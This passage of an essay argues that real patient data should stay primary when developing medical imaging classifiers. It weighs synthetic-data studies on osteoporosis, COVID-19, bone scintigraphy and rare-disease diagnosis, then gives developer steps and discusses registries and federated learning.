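### Real archives have gaps too

A critic could say that real data is not necessarily good data. A hospital's archive contains only the people who reached that hospital, and published research is no more complete. Of the 58 osteoporosis studies that Raja and Reddy reviewed, none focused mainly on people in sub-Saharan Africa, Central Asia or the Pacific Islands. A generator can at least produce more images of a neglected group.

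There is some evidence that adding synthetic data for underrepresented groups helps. When Peng and colleagues added synthetic neck ultrasounds of the age groups with the fewest participants, the AUROC for recognising people of 44 and under rose from 0.748 to 0.777, and for those of 60 and over from 0.790 to 0.814. In the COVID-19 study, the gain for the worst group was much larger. A classifier trained on 58,499 real slices had an average MCC of 0.78 across the age and sex groups, but only 0.17 in the worst group. Another classifier, trained first on 40,000 synthetic slices balanced by age and sex and then on just 585 real ones, reached 0.83 on average and 0.52 in the worst group.

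Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold saving in real data. This overstates the saving because their generator had trained on 62,829 real slices from other patients. Their description of the data split also suggests that they tested the classifiers on those same patients. If so, the generator may have passed information about the test patients to the classifiers.

The critic is right about the archives, but developers can keep real data primary without treating them as complete. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* warns that generators reproduce the biases in their training data unless developers deliberately correct for them and check the results for each group. Without outside information, a generator can only give more weight to a hospital's existing patients from a neglected group, and the hospital needs real patients from that group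 to find out whether this helped.

### Privacy law

Privacy rules can make real data unavailable to the people who need them. According to *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings*, these restrictions are especially severe for rare conditions. Synthetic data may then be the only data available.

Haberl, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, trained a classifier on bone scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the skeleton. The scans came from 181 patients at a centre in Brescia, and only 11 suggested that cancer had spread to the bones. The classifier did little better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.63 at the four outside test sites. The team then added synthetic scans from a generator trained on 9,170 patients in Vienna, 1,055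 of them with suspected bone metastases. With about 50 synthetic scans for every real one, the AUROC rose by 0.33 on average. Classifiers trained on the synthetic scans alone did about as well.

The last result counts against the rule that real images must stay in the training set, since the 181 local scans added little. But the benefit came from a large collection of real patients in Vienna, and the team tested it on 7,472 real scans. They also kept only the synthetic scans to which a separate classifier gave the requested label. This filter may have removed scans with faint metastases, and the team did not report sensitivity for these. Haberl and colleagues write that their findings do not justify replacing real data with generated data, and that their generator may not capture unusual scans, such as those of patients with drains or catheters.

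Synthetic data does not settle the privacy question either. Haberl and colleagues found no copies of real scans in their output, but they caution that no method can rule out someone reconstructing a patient's data from synthetic data.

Testing a classifier on real patient data is easier to reconcile with privacy law than training one on it. A developer can send the finished classifier to a hospital, which runs it on its own patients' images and returns only the number of cases found and missed for each form of the disease. No images leave the hospital, though very small counts may still need care because they could identify patients.

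### Diseases with too few patients

Some diseases are too rare for any amount of data sharing to produce a large dataset. Finetti and colleagues put the number of rare diseases at about 7,000 and the average wait for a diagnosis at six years. Asking for hundreds of real cases could leave patients with these diseases without any software, permanently.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, show how far written medical knowledge can make up for a shortage of real cases. Their model, RaDaR, reads a patient's notes and suggests diagnoses. For diseases with few published case reports, they had other language models write synthetic cases from Orphanet and the Human Phenotype Ontology, two databases that list the signs of rare diseases. In a test with a smaller version of the model, accuracy was 39.1% after training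 on synthetic cases alone and 37.6% after training on real case reports alone. Adding synthetic cases to real ones helped most for the diseases with the least real data, where accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points.

This is good evidence against a strict rule that classifiers must learn from individual patients. Still, the databases exist because doctors examined real patients and wrote down what they saw. Nearly 2,000 diseases were left out of the training data because nobody had recorded their signs in enough detail. A list of signs is also much easier to turn into a convincing paragraph than into a convincing photograph. Chen and colleagues kept real data primary in testing, where it matters most, by evaluating RaDaR on the records of real patients at four hospitals.

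When only five patients are available for testing, no method can establish that the software is reliable, since even a perfect score is consistent with a true miss rate of 45%. A developer could still release the software as a source of suggestions for a doctor to check, but should then state in the documentation how many real cases were available and that the sensitivity is unknown.

### Simulators and large pretrained models

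The premise about generators allows for built-in knowledge, and some generators have a great deal of it. The physics of a microbleed, for example, is the same even in a hospital that has never scanned one. Peng and colleagues trained their classifiers on images from Nano Banana, a model that no hospital had trained on its own patients. A developer with such a tool might reasonably ask why the hospital's 50 photographs should come first.

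Nobody has a list of what a large pretrained model has learned. When Peng and colleagues asked for images of older people's neck arteries, specifying only their age, the results could show large plaques or severe narrowing. A classifier trained on those images might learn that old arteries are always diseased. In another test, they requested Doppler ultrasound images, which show blood flow, with different degrees of narrowing. Individual parts looked right, but the anatomy, the flow colours and the blood-speed graph sometimes contradicted one another.

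These faults are easier to find in a simulator, because its designer can read the equations. For a simple lesion with well-understood physics, it seems reasonable to let the generator be built without patient data, as long as the developer still tests on patient data. A pretrained model deserves less trust, since classifiers trained on its images scored almost perfectly on those images and much worse on real patient data.

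### The cost of collecting

Real cases are slow and expensive to obtain, while a generator can make thousands of images in a weekend. For a small company, this may be the most persuasive objection to keeping real patient data primary.

But a developer who wants to detect more patients should compare the cost of each additional patient detected, rather than the cost per image, because a thousand easy images may add none. Generators also add costs because, as Haberl and colleagues note, they need updating when scanners or procedures change. Developers must still collect some real cases of each form of the disease for testing, so part of the collection cost is unavoidable.

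### Steps for a developer

For a team such as the eye clinic's, the argument leads to six steps.

1. **Set aside real test cases by patient.** Both eyes of one person, and any later photographs, must go on the same side of the split. With only 50 diseased retinas, the clinic can't spare 30 for testing. It can instead divide its patients into five groups and train five times, leaving out a different group each time. Every retina then gets one test by a classifier that has never seen it. If the five classifiers miss none of the 50, the rule of three puts the miss rate below about 6%, though this describes the training method and not one particular classifier.

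2. **Train the generator only on the training patients.** In the five-group scheme, this means five generators, and the same applies to any classifier that filters the images. If the clinic uses a pretrained generator whose training data are secret, it should test on photographs taken after the generator's release.

3. **Train baselines without synthetic images.** The clinic needs one baseline that uses real images alone and another that adds classical augmentation. It should compare them with the new classifier at the same specificity, and keep them in case it has to investigate a missed diagnosis later.

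4. **Report results by subtype.** Records often lack the necessary labels, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the information developers have to hand doesn't always match the ways in which software fails. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find the subtypes. Specialists can label them in the test set, a reviewer can look for patterns among the classifier's mistakes, or an algorithm can group similar images for a specialist to inspect.

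5. **Limit and record the synthetic share.** The clinic should choose a low ratio by testing on real validation images. The COVID-19 study also favours training on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards. With the same 40,000 synthetic slices and about 500 real ones, Ibrahim and colleagues got an MCC of 0.52 in the worst group this way, compared with 0.16 when they mixed the two. For each synthetic image, the clinic should record the generator's version, the prompt and whether a specialist checked it, so that nobody later trains a generator on it by mistake.

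6. **Spend on the missing cases.** The results by subtype show where real cases are fewest, and the next part of the budget should go there.

### Where the missing cases can come from

A hospital's own archive is often the easiest place to find real examples of subtle disease. If a patient was diagnosed with cancer in March, a scan from the previous summer that a radiologist read as normal may show the tumour when it was still faint. Searching for earlier scans like this finds cases that people miss, but a specialist has to confirm that the sign is visible, since some of the scans will be truly normal. Searching with the current classifier is faster, but it mostly finds cases that the classifier already recognises.

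One hospital's archive is too small for studying a rare disease, but a registry can combine patients from many hospitals. *Testing Synthetic Data Where It Matters Most*, from the European synthetic data project SYNTHIA, describes Webthal, a registry for people with β-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. Individual centres often look after only 50 to 100 of these patients. Researchers trained a GAN inside the registry's secure system, so no patient's record left it, and the synthetic patients reproduced the survival curves of the real ones. SYNTHIA says such data can also substantially increase a study's statistical power. That isn't true if the generator learned only from the study's own patients, because by the data processing inequality its output can't contain more information about the disease than their records do. The registry does add evidence, because it contains more real patients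 than any one centre.

Federated learning goes further and trains one model across hospitals that keep their data. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends back only the network's weights. A coordinator averages them, usually in proportion to the number of patients:

shared weights = sum over hospitals of (hospital's patients ÷ all patients) × hospital's weights

The hospitals then start from the shared version and repeat the process many times. SYNTHEMA, an EU-funded project on rare blood diseases, is combining this method with synthetic data for sickle cell disease and acute myeloid leukaemia. It also uses encryption-like techniques to let hospitals compute a joint result without seeing one another's contributions, and adds random noise to hide individual patients.

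A federated model can still miss a rare form, because three unusual patients in a hospital of 10,000 have little weight in the average, and the noise may hide them altogether. Testing across hospitals avoids the averaging problem, since each hospital can report its rare cases separately. If ten hospitals each have three patients with a subtle form and a classifier finds them all, any one hospital can conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 63%. With all 30 cases, the hospitals can conclude that it is below 10%.
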